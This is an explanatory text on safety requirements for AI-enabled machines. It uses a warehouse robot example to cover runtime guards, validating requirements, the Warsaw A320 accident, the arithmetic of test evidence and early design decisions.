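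In the easier case, the machine already has an independent safety function, like the system that shuts down a nuclear reactor. The engineers only have to show that the AI cannot interfere with it. An erratic AI then causes unnecessary shutdowns, a reliability problem that requires much less rigorous evidence. In the harder case, there is no such function, and a monitor hands control back to the old software when the AI approaches a dangerous state. The engineers must then show that the monitor acts in time, that the old software can recover from the state at handover, and that neither the AI nor the monitor can make the old software fail. In both cases, the AI could even keep learning in use, because the safety argument does not depend on what it has learned.

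The warehouse could use a laser scanner that measures the distance to the nearest object ahead, with a short program that limits the robot's speed accordingly. The detector would then need no safety requirements. But the scanner cannot tell a worker from a pallet, so the program must treat every object as a person who may start walking towards the robot. By the formula above, the robot needs 4.9 metres of clear space at full speed and 2.85 metres at 1 metre per second. It would have to slow down for every trolley left in an aisle. If that halved its speed over a third of its route, each trip would take a third longer.

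The detector could recover the lost time by recognizing the trolley and letting the robot pass at full speed. But if it mistook a kneeling worker for a trolley, the worker would be in danger, so the detector would need safety requirements again. Winther and Fredriksen accept that a monitor discards any output it cannot approve, even if that output is better than anything the old software could produce. They note that a monitor can give the AI more freedom by watching the machine's state and intervening at the last moment, but only if the machine changes state slowly enough.

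Their case rests on argument and simplified diagrams rather than measurements, and one of their examples shows that avoiding AI can also require work outside the machine. A car could keep to its lane without AI by following an antenna cable in the road, but somebody would have to lay the cable. They concede that AI is sometimes the only realistic option, such as in autonomous driving. Looking for a guard first is still sensible, because even a partial guard may greatly relax the requirements on the AI. The scanner that catches all but 1 in 1,000 of the detector's failures allows the detector to fail a thousand times as often for the same level of safety.

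A guard works better for the picking rate than for the collision. The load on a worker builds up over days, which leaves plenty of time to intervene, and a few lines of conventional code can reject any schedule that would take somebody over the weekly limit. The scheduling software could then learn from its data without restriction. In December, enforcing the limit would mean late parcels or extra staff. The guard counts only what people lift, so the warehouse would still depend on workers to report exhaustion and stress.

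## Judging requirements against the goals and constraints

The warehouse now has requirements for its detector, brakes, aisles and scheduling software, and someone other than their writers should judge them before designers rely on them. The reviewer must check whether each requirement is well written and whether a system that met all of them would keep workers from harm. The international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148, *Systems and software engineering* (2018), calls the first check *requirements verification*, which confirms that the requirements are well formed, and the second *requirements validation*, which confirms that they define the right system, as its stakeholders intend.

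Validation is the harder task, and mistakes in it are dangerous. In *Analyzing Software Requirements Errors in Safety-Critical, Embedded Systems* (1993), Robyn Lutz examined 387 software errors that testers had found in the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. The safety-related errors came most often from gaps between the documented requirements and those the system needed, and from misunderstandings about how the software connected to the rest of the system. Firesmith (2006), in *Engineering Safety-Related Requirements for Software-Intensive Systems*, cites a finding by Britain's Health and Safety Executive that inadequate specification was the primary cause of 44 per cent of 34 incidents. The sample is small, and choosing one primary cause takes judgement, but the finding agrees with Lutz's.

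### Well-written requirements

The standard lists nine characteristics of a good requirement. The *Guide to Writing Requirements V4* (2023), from the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE), uses the same nine and explains them roughly as follows. The examples are from the warehouse.

| Characteristic | What it means | A requirement that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary | Some need would go unmet without it | "The robot shall be yellow", if nobody can connect the colour to a need |
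| Appropriate | Its detail suits the level of the system it describes | A requirement for the whole warehouse that names a camera model |
| Unambiguous | Every reader understands it in the same way | "The robot shall slow down near people" |
| Complete | It gives every condition and figure the reader needs | "The robot shall stop within 2 metres", with no speed or load |
| Singular | It makes one demand | "The robot shall brake for workers and record every stop" |
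| Feasible | Engineers can achieve it at acceptable cost and risk | "The detector shall miss nobody" |
| Verifiable | Someone can show whether the system meets it | "The pace of work shall feel fair" |
| Correct | It represents the need it came from accurately | "The detector shall report standing workers", when the constraint protects all workers |
| Conforming | It follows the organisation's agreed pattern | A demand buried in a paragraph of explanation |

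A set of requirements should also be complete, consistent, feasible as a whole, comprehensible, and open to validation.

INCOSE adds 42 writing rules, which work better for requirements on individual parts, such as a brake, than for safety constraints. They discourage the word "not", although most constraints rule something out. They also treat "if practicable" as an escape clause, although British employers have a legal duty to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. A reviewer who applied the rules mechanically would reject the constraint that the robot must not come too close to a worker. It makes more sense to apply them strictly to the requirements for parts.

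A requirement can do well on all nine characteristics and still permit an unsafe system. Firesmith's example of a well-formed requirement is that, under normal operating conditions, a subway train shall not move with a door open more than once in 10,000 trips on average. It has a condition, a criterion and a threshold, and Firesmith defines a trip as a movement from one station to the next. But if a line has 30 trains that each make 300 trips a day, that is 9,000 trips, so the requirement would allow a train to move with a door open almost every day. The threshold makes the requirement dangerous, though Firesmith meant the example only to illustrate the form.

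Checking whether a requirement is "correct" means comparing it only with the need above it, so the check can miss such cases. If the need is wrong, or nobody listed the hazard, people can still get hurt even when every requirement accurately reflects the need it came from.

### The entailment test

Customers want a machine to change something in the world around it. For example, they want a lift to stop level with the floor, and they don't care when its software switches off the motor. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, points out that software can sense and control only a few things directly. Any argument that it will produce the desired result therefore also depends on facts about the world. He writes the argument as

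E, S ⊢ R

Here R is the requirement on the world, S is the specification of what the machine does, and E is the set of domain assumptions. ⊢ means that R follows logically from E and S alone. Zave, who developed the idea with Jackson in *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997), writes that their framework makes it possible to determine exactly when requirements engineering has succeeded. For a safety review, R is the constraint and S is everything the engineers demand of the parts.

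In Jackson's lift example, a sensor switches on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car rises another 8 inches after the motor stops. If the software stops the motor as soon as the sensor switches on, the car halts a quarter of an inch below the floor. If wear then lets the car rise 9 inches instead of 8, it halts three quarters of an inch above the floor and a passenger trips, although the software still meets its specification.

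To test the argument, the reviewer looks for a situation in which E and S both hold but the constraint is still broken. In the warehouse, suppose a worker stands at a shelf beside the robot's path, in plain view, and the detector reports them in good time. The brake controller doesn't brake, because it is only required to brake for people in the path. When the robot is 1.5 metres away, the worker steps back into the path. The controller brakes within half a second, as required, but the robot is still moving at 1.4 metres per second when it hits the worker. Nobody runs, the floor is dry, and every part meets its requirement. The engineers need another requirement, for example that the robot must pass anyone beside its path at no more than 1 metre per second. At that speed it can stop in 0.75 metres.

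Van Lamsweerde adds in *From Worlds to Machines* that the assumptions and specifications must be consistent, because any conclusion follows from a contradiction. If engineers assume in one place that nobody enters the aisles while the robots are running, and in another that people pick items there while the robots are running, they can "prove" that no robot will hit anyone.

### The thrust reversers at Warsaw

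An argument can also pass this test but fail in practice because an assumption is false. The standard example is the landing mentioned earlier, in which the thrust reversers of a Lufthansa Airbus A320 stayed locked on a wet runway at Warsaw on 14 September 1993. According to the usual account, the designers assumed that the wheels turn whenever the aircraft is moving along the runway, but this was false when the wheels hydroplaned, or skimmed over the water. Van Lamsweerde gives this explanation only as a possible cause.

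The official accident report, which the University of Bielefeld (1996) put online, describes a different mechanism. The reversers could deploy only when the shock absorbers on both main landing legs were compressed, which took a load of at least 6,300 kilograms on each, regardless of wheel speed. The crew had heard warnings of sudden changes in the wind, so they approached fast and leaned the aircraft to the right against a crosswind. The right leg touched down 770 metres along the runway, and the left leg followed nine seconds later, 755 metres further on. The reversers stayed locked until then, and the crew could not override the lock. The aircraft left the end of the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment, and a crew member and a passenger died.

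In Jackson's terms, the specification was that when the pilot selects the reversers, they deploy if and only if both legs are compressed. The domain assumption was that both legs are compressed exactly when the aircraft is on the ground. Together these entail the desired result that the reversers work on the ground and never in the air. The investigators found that the aircraft was in working order, and the reversers began to deploy within a few seconds of the left leg touching down. The software therefore seems to have met its specification, but the assumption was false for nine seconds.

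Water contributed to the accident by weakening the braking, especially near the end of the runway. The wheel brakes and one of the two conditions for the spoilers (panels on the wings that reduce lift) also depended on wheel speed. The report criticises the crew too, for landing too fast with a strong tailwind when they could have abandoned the landing and tried again. But an engineer who believed the usual account might correct the wheel-speed logic and leave the reversers' rule unchanged.

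### Six checks, in order

A reviewer can check the warehouse's requirements in six steps, starting with those that need only the documents.

The reviewer first traces each requirement up to the reason it exists and down to the design decisions that achieve it. *Application of a Safety-Driven Design Methodology to an Outer Planet Exploration Mission* (Owens, Herring and colleagues, 2008) does this for a lander much like the one described earlier, with the same limit of 10 metres per second. It links the accident, the hazard and the constraint to the decisions to include a speed sensor and a contingency mode for excessive speed. A requirement may be unnecessary if it has no upward link, and nothing enforces a constraint that has no downward link.

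For full coverage, every hazard needs requirements that pass the entailment test, and the software needs defined behaviour for every situation it may meet. In *Software Requirements Analysis for Real-Time Process-Control Systems* (1991), Jaffe, Leveson and colleagues give criteria for the software, which they model as a machine that moves between states. Each state must have a rule for every possible input. They also require a rule for an input that never arrives. Other criteria cover values outside the expected range, data that is too old to trust, inputs that arrive faster than the software can process them, and behaviour at start-up.

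These criteria expose another gap in the warehouse requirements. The brake controller must act within half a second of a report, but no requirement covers what happens when the detector stops sending anything, so if the camera freezes, the robot keeps driving. The criteria are less useful inside the detector, where "every possible input" means every possible image.

The next check is consistency, and software can do part of it. Engineers using FRET, a NASA tool, write requirements in restricted English, with set places for the condition, the component, the timing and the response. FRET translates these into temporal logic, which a program can analyse. For example, a robot might be required to stop at once if the lights fail, and never to stand in an exit. These requirements are consistent, because both can hold as long as the lights never fail while the robot is crossing an exit. A stronger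 property, *realisability*, requires that some machine could meet every requirement whatever its surroundings do. The two requirements fail this test because the robot doesn't control the lights. The conflict matters because people may need the exits during a power cut. FRET can check for realisability too.

Translating requirements into logic is laborious, and ordinary English is ambiguous. *Fighting AI with AI* (Mavridou, Gopinath and Păsăreanu, 2025) therefore proposes that a language model list several possible meanings of each requirement. Software would then show engineers concrete scenarios in which the meanings differ, and the engineers would choose between them. This keeps the decision with people, but the paper presents an idea and reports no measured results. Its example also shows that exact logic can depend on an inexact judgement. To check whether a rover has reached a traffic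 cone, a monitor has another learned model compare each image with a caption, and it accepts any similarity score above 0.4.

The fourth check is whether the assumptions are true, which engineers cannot determine from documents alone. *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (2025), a survey of published research, concludes that validation depends heavily on knowledge of the field concerned. Van Lamsweerde describes a method called obstacle analysis, in which engineers look for anything that could make an assumption false. In his example, a car releases its handbrake when the engine speeds up, on the assumption that the engine speeds up only when the driver presses the accelerator. But the engine also speeds up when the air conditioning starts, so the car might release its handbrake by itself.

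In the warehouse, assumptions also need numbers. The goal allows the hazard once in about 18 million encounters between a robot and a worker. If someone runs in 1 encounter in 10,000, and 1 in 1,800 of those encounters leads to the hazard, running alone would use up the whole allowance, even with a perfect detector. Van Lamsweerde notes that engineers have little support for handling requirements that involve probabilities, so the reviewer may have to do this arithmetic by hand.

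The reviewer then asks whether a useless system, such as a robot that never moves, could satisfy the requirements. Finally, each requirement must be verifiable with a test the warehouse can afford.

### Auditing five requirements

**"The robot shall operate safely"** passes the entailment test, since a robot that operated safely would satisfy every constraint. But it fails almost every other test, and is at best a title for a list of requirements. Firesmith uses nearly the same sentence as an example of ambiguity, and asks how safe the system must be and in what way. No tester could show that the robot had failed to meet it.

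**"The detector shall achieve 94% mean average precision."** This has the opposite problem, because it is easy to test but hardly constrains the danger. *Precision* is the share of a detector's reports that are right, and *recall* is the share of real objects that it finds. Testers plot precision against recall as they vary the confidence the detector needs to report an object. The area under the curve is the average precision for one class of object, and the mean over all classes is the final score. With five classes, a detector could score 98 per cent on pallets, trolleys, forklifts and robots but only 78 per cent on people, and the mean would still be 94. The score also covers many confidence settings, while the robot runs on one. The requirement includes no distance or time, so the reviewer cannot trace it to the constraint.

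**"The detector shall detect 99% of people within 4.9 metres."** This requirement at least includes the distance needed to stop. But the detector has to report a worker before the gap shrinks to 4.9 metres, and one that first notices the worker at 1 metre has still detected them "within 4.9 metres". The requirement also doesn't specify whether the 99% refers to images or encounters. If it means images, the danger depends on whether errors repeat from one image to the next. If it means encounters, the detector could meet the requirement while failing ten times a day, which is 180 times the permitted rate. Workers kneel in 1 encounter in 100, so a detector that missed every kneeling worker and nobody else would pass. A detector that reported a person in every image would also pass, but the robot would never move.

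**A version with conditions, subgroups, confidence and a fallback.** To keep each requirement singular, the engineers have to write several:

1. In each listed kind of lighting, the detector shall report a worker who is in the robot's path, or within 1 metre of it, before the gap falls to 4.9 metres. It shall do so in all but 1 in 18,000 encounters for each listed posture.
2. The detector shall report a person who is not there in at most 1 image in 100,000.
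3. The test team shall show that the detector meets both limits with 95 per cent confidence, using encounters that played no part in its training.
4. The brake controller shall limit the robot to 1 metre per second while a reported worker is beside its path.
5. If a light meter gives a reading outside the listed range, or the detector sends nothing for 0.2 seconds, the brake controller shall slow the robot to 0.5 metres per second within 1 second. The robot shall stop only when it is clear of every way out.

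The first requirement protects kneeling workers separately, and the useless detector fails the second. At ten images a second, the limit on false reports allows about one false stop every three hours. The fallback relies on a light meter and a timer because a detector that has stopped working can't be relied on to detect its own failure. The laser scanner still has to stop the robot for people while the robot leaves the exit.

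These requirements are much better, but they still depend on the earlier assumptions about running, wet floors, the braking rule and the scanner. The reviewer should attach these assumptions to the requirements.

**"The scheduling software shall keep the average picking rate at or below 200 items an hour."** Anyone can check from the software's records whether this health requirement is met. But the average can stay within the limit while an individual worker is exhausted, and the limit doesn't account for longer walks or the weight of the items. The reviewer can trace the requirement up to the constraint on pace, but cannot show that meeting it is enough for workers to recover between shifts.

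Jackson describes a similar problem with a lift. A customer wants the lift to cancel a passenger's request if that passenger gets out early. No software can do this with ordinary equipment, because nothing tells it who got out. Someone has to change the environment first. The scheduling software can't sense exhaustion either, so the warehouse has to give it a source of information:

1. The scheduling software shall reject any schedule that takes a worker's lifted load over seven days above the limit for that worker's group.
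2. When a worker reports pain or fatigue that has lasted into a new shift, the software shall reduce that worker's rate by a fifth before the next shift, until the worker reports recovery.

The fifth is a placeholder. The new assumption is that workers will report pain, which is probably false if a lower rate means lower pay. The warehouse would have to protect their pay and keep the anonymous survey as a check. The University of York's *Validation of safety requirements*, guidance written for hospitals, recommends getting feedback from stakeholders through interviews or simulations, but warns that this is not sufficient alone. Pickers could tell the reviewer within minutes whether anybody would use the reporting button, but not whether the load limit will protect their shoulders in five years.

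### How many encounters would be enough?

Even a clear requirement may be impossible to verify by testing. Suppose a detector fails in a proportion p of encounters, independently each time. The chance that it gets through n encounters without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a test without failures to support the claim that the true rate is below p with 95 per cent confidence, this chance must be no more than 5 per cent. That gives

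n ≈ 3/p

because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. For a failure rate of one in a million, the testers need 3 million encounters without a failure. A warehouse with 1,000 encounters a day would take about eight years to provide them.

| Claim | Encounters without failure | Time in one warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 days |
| 1 in 18,000, all workers together | 54,000 | 54 days |
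| 1 in 18,000, kneeling workers only | 54,000 | 15 years |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 8 years |
| 1 in 18 million, the whole system | 54 million | 148 years |

The separate requirement that protects kneeling workers is one of the hardest to verify. The warehouse has only about ten encounters with kneeling workers a day, so verification takes a long time.

These figures are optimistic. A single failure raises the number of encounters needed from 3/p to about 4.7/p. Retraining produces a new detector, so strictly the engineers must start the count again. A detector that fails exactly at the permitted rate has only a 5 per cent chance of passing. To have a 90 per cent chance, its failure rate must be nearly thirty times lower than the permitted rate.

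The same arithmetic applies to health. If none of 60 workers reports lasting pain in a month, that supports the claim that fewer than 5 per cent of similar workers would. For a group of 20 older workers, a month with no reports is compatible with a true rate of up to 14 per cent. The survey covers everyone who works there now, but it is weak evidence about people the warehouse hires later.

Engineers can replace some of this waiting with other evidence. They can stage encounters with kneeling people. At one a minute, 54,000 encounters would take 900 hours, which is expensive but possible. The people, clothing and positions must vary, because repeated passes by the same person in the same clothes are hardly independent. Several warehouses can pool their records if their conditions are similar. Engineers can also run the detector in shadow mode on trolleys that people push, so that its failures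 hurt nobody. They can measure the brakes' stopping distance and use physics to predict the rest.

Dividing the claim between two devices saves testing time only if testers can reproduce the detector's failures on demand, for example by restaging every scene it has missed. Supporting the detector's failure rate of 1 in 18,000 takes 54,000 encounters, and supporting the scanner's rate of 1 in 1,000 takes only 3,000. But the scanner's 3,000 must be encounters in which the detector has already failed. At one failure in 18,000 encounters, collecting them naturally takes 54 million encounters, the same as testing the whole system. Testers cannot restage a kind of failure that has not happened yet, so part of the claim will still rest on an argument that a laser and a camera fail for different reasons.

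If these methods don't produce enough evidence, the owner can make a weaker claim and reduce the harm a collision would do. Halving a robot's speed cuts its energy in a collision to a quarter. The owner could start with slow robots and raise their speed as their safety record grows.

### Do reviewers find the defects?

Human reviewers miss many faults in requirements documents. In *An Experimental Study of Fault Detection in User Requirements Documents* (1992), Schneider, Martin and Tsai gave nine teams the same document, in which they had planted faults. An average team found about a third of them, and all nine together found about three quarters. If each team had found a random third, the nine together would have found about 97 per cent. Some faults were evidently hard for every team to find, so adding reviewers with the same habits has limited value.

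Giving reviewers different tasks works better than giving them all the same checklist. *Comparing Detection Methods for Software Requirements Inspections* (Porter, Votta and Basili, 1995) reports an experiment with 48 graduate students in 16 teams. Reviewers who each followed a procedure for one class of fault found more faults than those who used a general checklist, and the checklist was no better than no method. Team meetings produced no net gain, because the faults they revealed were offset by faults that reviewers had found but then failed to report. The participants were students reading short specifications, but the result suggests assigning one reviewer to challenge the assumptions and another to look for missing inputs.

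Software is good at finding wording that may signal a problem, such as vague adjectives and unclear pronouns. In *Rapid Quality Assurance with Requirements Smells*, Femmer and colleagues (2017) tested a program that looks for such signs. On average, it found 82 per cent of the problems it was designed to find, and 59 per cent of its warnings were correct. Contradictions between requirements are harder to find. In *Automated Requirement Contradiction Detection Through Formal Logic and LLMs*, Gärtner and Göhlich (2024) combined a language model with logical rules and found 60 per cent of the contradictions, clearly more than the language model found alone. Models have improved a great deal since then, so current ones would probably find more.

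A more basic criticism is that wording scores may have little to do with results. Frattini and colleagues (2024), in *Applying Bayesian Data Analysis for Causal Inference about Requirements Quality*, asked 25 people from industry and universities to draw models of a system from four flawed requirements. Ambiguous pronouns led to wrong connections in the models, but the passive voice had only a minor effect. INCOSE's rules warn against both, so a tool that counted every broken rule equally would reward a writer as much for removing a passive as for clarifying a pronoun. The experiment was small and measured errors in diagrams rather than accidents, but those errors are a consequence of the wording, which a wording score doesn't measure.

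None of these studies shows that a reviewer or a program would have questioned the assumption about landing legs at Warsaw. In the chapter *Integrating Safety into System Engineering* of her book, Leveson expects that experts, rather than automated tools or formal proofs, will find most safety-related errors in specifications. She bases this on experience and gives no data. Prompting a current language model may well turn up the possibility that an aircraft can land on one leg, since accident reports describe it. Someone who knows the aircraft still has to find out how often that happens and what the software will do when it does.

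### From the audit to the safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The audit supplies much of its structure. The safety goal is the main claim, the entailment arguments connect it to the requirements, and test results support the requirements. Van Lamsweerde describes how engineers can chain such arguments into a tree, where each requirement or assumption supports the one above it. The safety case should also include the reviewer's unresolved doubts, so that whoever approves the robot can see them.

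Assumptions need particular care, because they can become false after approval. Owens and colleagues say that a change in an assumption should trigger a new safety analysis, which requires somebody to notice the change. The warehouse could therefore give each assumption an owner and a warning sign:

| Assumption | Owner | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody runs in the aisles | Shift manager | The scanner records a person and a robot approaching each other faster than 3.6 metres per second |
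| The robot slows by at least 2 metres per second squared | Maintenance team | A weekly test stop takes too long |
| The scanner catches all but 1 in 1,000 of the detector's failures | Safety engineer | Both devices miss the same person |
| Workers below the weekly load limit recover before their next shift | Occupational health nurse | More than 5 per cent of a group report lasting pain or fatigue |

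A safety case can also become a formality. After a fire destroyed a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan in 2006 and killed all 14 people on board, Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers. The people preparing it had widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway, since it had flown for decades. Leveson has warned that people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. A reviewer whose job is to find dangers, such as a worker stepping backwards into the robot's path, is more likely to resist this bias.

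## Why the goals and constraints should come before design

The Nimrod had been in service for more than thirty years when its safety case was prepared, so even a perfect review would have left the fuel pipes and hot-air ducts where earlier engineers had put them. Engineers who want goals and constraints written before design make five claims: early choices fix most of a system's safety, early measures work better, late corrections cost more, missing or wrong requirements cause accidents, and criteria written afterwards tend to match what the system already does. The evidence for some of these claims is thin, although people often repeat them as if they were settled.

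### What "before design" means

An AI-enabled system rarely has a single moment at which design begins. A supplier may have trained the robot's detector before the warehouse had a roof, and engineers may retrain it every month after the warehouse opens. What matters is whether people can still change their minds cheaply. "Before design" therefore means before the choices that are costly to reverse, and for AI these are mainly the following:

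| Choice | An example from the warehouse | What a reversal involves |
|---|---|---|
| The task given to the AI | The software sets the picking rate as well as the robots' routes | Managers have to redo staffing and delivery promises that rely on the pace it sets |
| Sensors | Each robot has one camera, close to the floor | Engineers refit fifty robots and collect new images |
| Architecture | One network controls everything from the camera to the brakes | Engineers rebuild the software and its safety argument to add an independent brake controller |
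| Data collection | The images show workers standing in good light | Annotators label new images, and testers stage new encounters |
| Training objective | The route planner earns points for parcels per hour | Engineers retrain and retest the planner |

The robot's top speed is not in the table because an engineer can lower it in an afternoon. The distance at which the detector must report a worker depends on that speed, so it can be set after the speed is chosen. The constraint on dangerous contact must be set before either, because it is a reason to choose one speed over another.

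*Safety Analysis in Early Concept Development and Requirements Generation* (Leveson, 2018) describes a similar order of work. Analysts write high-level safety requirements while the concept is still taking shape, use them to help choose the architecture, and refine them as more decisions are made. Design can start before the specification is complete, as long as each requirement comes before the choices it should govern.

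Fleming and Leveson (2015) concede in *Including Safety during Early Development Phases of Future Air Traffic Management Concepts* that traditional methods often produce little useful information early in development. One early analysis of a new air traffic system listed "human error" and "design flaw, coding error, software OS problem" as causes, which would fit almost any system that contains people and software. They also considered STPA more useful once a design has some detail, although Leveson and Thomas later wrote that analysts can start it at the concept stage.

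Fleming and Leveson answer this with a variant that starts with the concept document, a plain-language description of how the system will operate. Analysts use it to work out who will control what, draw the control structure it implies, and look for hazardous scenarios. Fleming and Leveson applied this to an American plan for aircraft to follow computed paths, fixed in space and time, from gate to gate. One of their first constraints was that aircraft must stay at least 5 nautical miles apart en route. Analysts could write that without knowing how the computers would work, because they only had to know the hazard, not its causes. Similarly, a sketch of the warehouse floor is enough to show that robots and people will meet.

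A warehouse that buys a finished detector can't influence how the supplier trained it. The costly choices the warehouse does make are the contract, the aisle layout and the tasks it gives the software, so for the buyer, setting goals and constraints "before design" means setting them before signing the contract.

### How much do early choices fix?

Safety engineers often say that 70 to 80 per cent of the decisions that affect safety are made in the concept stage, and some put the upper figure at 90. The estimate goes back to Frola and Miller's *System Safety in Aircraft Acquisition* (1984), a study for the US Department of Defense by the Logistics Management Institute.

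Writers have stated the figure more confidently as they have repeated it. In her 2011 book, Leveson wrote that Frola and Miller "claim" it. Four years later, Fleming and Leveson wrote that the defence community had estimated it, and rounded it to 80 per cent in a diagram. Rising and Leveson (2018), in *Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis of space launch vehicles*, wrote that Frola and Miller "found" it. They then subtracted it from 100 to conclude that only 20 to 30 per cent of safety-critical decisions remain when engineers carry out their first fault tree analysis, which traces an accident back to component failures. None of these works adds data to support the figure.

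The original study probably had little evidence for the figure either. *Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of System Safety*, a master's thesis (Jones, 1987), draws heavily on a 1984 study by the same institute, almost certainly Frola and Miller's. According to that study, nobody formally logged the successes and failures of safety programmes, so it gave examples instead. Miller was one of the founders of system safety and his judgement deserves respect, but the figure is probably only a judgement. It is also unclear how to count the decisions. Letting robots and people share the aisles and setting the height of a camera would each count as one decision, though the first matters far more.

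Tan, Otto and Wood (2017), in *Relative impact of early versus late design decisions in systems development*, provide better evidence, though about cost rather than safety. They traced change requests, failure reports and altered requirements at an aerospace firm that develops drones back to the decisions that caused them. Decisions made before the firm froze its concept accounted for 34 per cent of the programme's expected cost, and those made before it froze the detailed design accounted for 86 per cent. The familiar 80 per cent therefore fits this firm only if "early" includes most of the design work. About half of the cost depended on decisions made between the two freezes, which is a reason to keep deriving requirements throughout that period.

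Tan and colleagues also found that the firm revised more than half of its concept decisions. Settling goals at this stage can still make sense, partly because a goal about injuries doesn't specify a technology, so it can't fail in some of the ways that a decision to use a certain battery can. But the finding is a reason not to write detailed numbers too soon.

Evidence about deaths comes from construction. Occupational Health & Safety's *Enhancing Safety Before Breaking Ground* (2008) describes a European report that traced about 60 per cent of fatal accidents on building sites to decisions made before work began there, including how to organise the work. Behm (2004), in *Establishing the Link between Construction Fatalities and Disabling Injuries*, wanted architects and design engineers to consider the safety of construction workers. In a review published the following year, he linked 42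 per cent of 224 deaths in the United States to design. Both figures depend on hindsight, because a reviewer who knows how a worker fell can usually suggest a guardrail that would have prevented it. They also measure different things, so their rough agreement means little. They do support the more modest claim that designers could have prevented a substantial share of these deaths.

### Removing a hazard instead of guarding against it

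Occupational safety specialists rank protective measures in a *hierarchy of controls*. The best measure is eliminating the hazard, followed by replacing it with something less dangerous, then barriers and other engineering controls, then rules and training, and finally protective equipment. Elimination ranks first because it needs no maintenance and, unlike a warning sign, works even if nobody is paying attention.

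*Prevention through design* applies this ranking to the timing of the work. GX Contractor's *Safety In, Hazards Out* (2013) defines it as addressing health and safety needs during design to prevent or minimise hazards in the construction, manufacture, use, maintenance and disposal of facilities, materials and equipment. The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) leads a national initiative to promote it. Occupational Health & Safety describes one method with separate reviews for the conceptual design, the detailed design and maintenance, so that the first review takes place while the concept can still change.

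The history of system safety engineering shows why safety requirements should be set early for machines without an operator. According to Jones, aircraft designers had long relied on pilots to cope with failures, and put much effort into emergency procedures for them. Ballistic missiles had no pilot. While testing its first missiles in the early 1960s, the US Air Force lost five silos and at least five people, and traced many of the incidents to faults in design, operational planning and management. It issued its first formal system safety requirements in 1962. Designers of driverless cars and warehouse robots are in much the same position, because they can't rely on an operator to cope with failures.

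Jones also retells an example of engineers removing a dangerous state from a design. The CH-47D helicopter carried loads on a single hook, and designers proposed three hooks to hold the load more securely. A safety engineer realised that if one hook jammed while the others opened, the crew would probably lose control. The designers changed the mechanism so that either all the hooks opened or none did. Otherwise, the crew would have needed a procedure for a jammed hook that they could carry out in seconds while the load swung beneath them.

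In the warehouse, the most valuable early measure may be a floor plan. Robots and workers meet 1,000 times a day because they share the aisles. With separate aisles and a few crossings, they might meet only 50 times. The safety goal would then allow the hazard once in about 900,000 encounters instead of once in 18 million. If the laser scanner still caught all but 1 in 1,000 of the detector's failures, the detector could fail once in 900 encounters instead of once in 18,000. Testers could support that claim by staging 2,700 encounters without a failure, which would take 45 hours at one a minute. Supporting the stricter claim would take 900 hours. Once the shelves are up, the owner has to pay for either the stricter detector or moving the shelves.

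Eliminating one hazard can increase another. Separate aisles might make workers walk further or carry goods to the crossings, which could strain their backs. Planners can compare layouts for both hazards before the robots arrive. If the extra carrying is discovered afterwards, the easiest remedy left will probably be training in lifting. Early decisions about the software's task can also remove the need for some safeguards. If managers never let it set the picking rate, nobody has to build a guard against the rates it might choose.

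One practical objection comes from NIOSH's own work, a 2024 commentary by John Howard and Paul Schulte on managing AI risks at work. According to a summary by the CDC, the US public health agency to which NIOSH belongs, they accept that eliminating risks before deployment fits prevention through design. But they say employers, workers and safety practitioners would need computer science skills to verify independently that an AI system will be safe, and that acquiring these skills would be burdensome. This is plainly true for most warehouses, where the manager can't inspect a neural network and may not be able to hire anybody who can.

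*Practical Strategies to Manage AI Hazards in the Workplace* (Sadowski and Howard, 2025) separates "prevention through work design" from "prevention through software design". The organisation using the system can do the first, but only developers can do the second. A manager who has never trained a model can still decide that robots and people will use different aisles, or that no schedule may exceed a worker's weekly load. The employer can set these limits and leave the supplier to prove that the software keeps to them. Howard and Schulte's other options, such as joint evaluations with the developer, independent audits and certification, would help employers check that proof.

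The reply has limits, since a small warehouse has little power over a large supplier and may have to accept the product as it is or go without. According to the CDC summary, design risks may also not appear until deployment, and people may then struggle to trace a problem to its source in the algorithm. Auditors can miss such risks as easily as employers can. These risks are a reason for caution in the first months of use, but they don't make the aisle plan less valuable.

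### Does late correction cost more?

Engineers have often quoted large figures for the cost of correcting a mistake late. Tan and colleagues collect several from earlier work. Ricoh, a maker of office machines, reported that a design defect cost $35 to fix during design and $690,000 in the field, almost 20,000 times as much. NASA has estimated that defects found in operation cost 50 times as much as those found in early concept work, and the software engineer Barry Boehm gave a ratio of 10. Ratios this far apart can hardly measure the same thing. Some of the figures engineers quote have no traceable source. The software consultant Laurent Bossavit followed one widely copied set, attributed to IBM, back to course notes from 1981.

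Tan and colleagues found that late detection multiplied the drone maker's cost of reworking concept decisions by more than ten. They also reviewed ten failures at other projects. In one, teams building the Airbus A380 used different versions of their design software, and the wiring did not fit during final assembly. Tan and colleagues attribute 18.5 per cent of the programme's total cost to this mistake. The ten cases show how costly such failures can be, but they were chosen because they were notorious, so they cannot give a typical cost ratio.

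The best-known challenge to the claim that late fixes take much more effort comes from software. Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2017), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, tested it on 171 projects from 2006 to 2014. The teams had recorded when they introduced and removed each defect and how much effort the repair took. Menzies and colleagues found no consistent or substantial increase in the time needed to fix defects that survived into later phases. They suggest that the effect may be a historical relic that now occurs only in certain kinds of project.

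This is a serious result, and it shows that late software fixes don't always cost a hundred times more. But the projects all followed the Team Software Process, a disciplined method with frequent reviews, so they may have avoided the tangled code that makes late repairs expensive. The study also measured only the developers' effort, not the cost of a recall, a closed warehouse or an injury. Most importantly for a robot, changing software is different from changing steel, concrete or a collection of labelled images.

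Evidence that software is safe may be hard to obtain later, even when the software is easy to change. Britain ordered eight Chinook Mk3 helicopters in 1995 and received them from 2001, but the Ministry of Defence could not show that their flight software met its safety standards. According to the National Audit Office's 2008 report, the contract had not required the supplier to provide the software documentation and code needed to show this. The helicopters stayed largely out of use for years, and their expected total cost rose above £400 million. Adding that requirement before the ministry signed would have cost almost nothing. A warehouse that buys a detector without a right to its test records may make the same mistake on a smaller scale.

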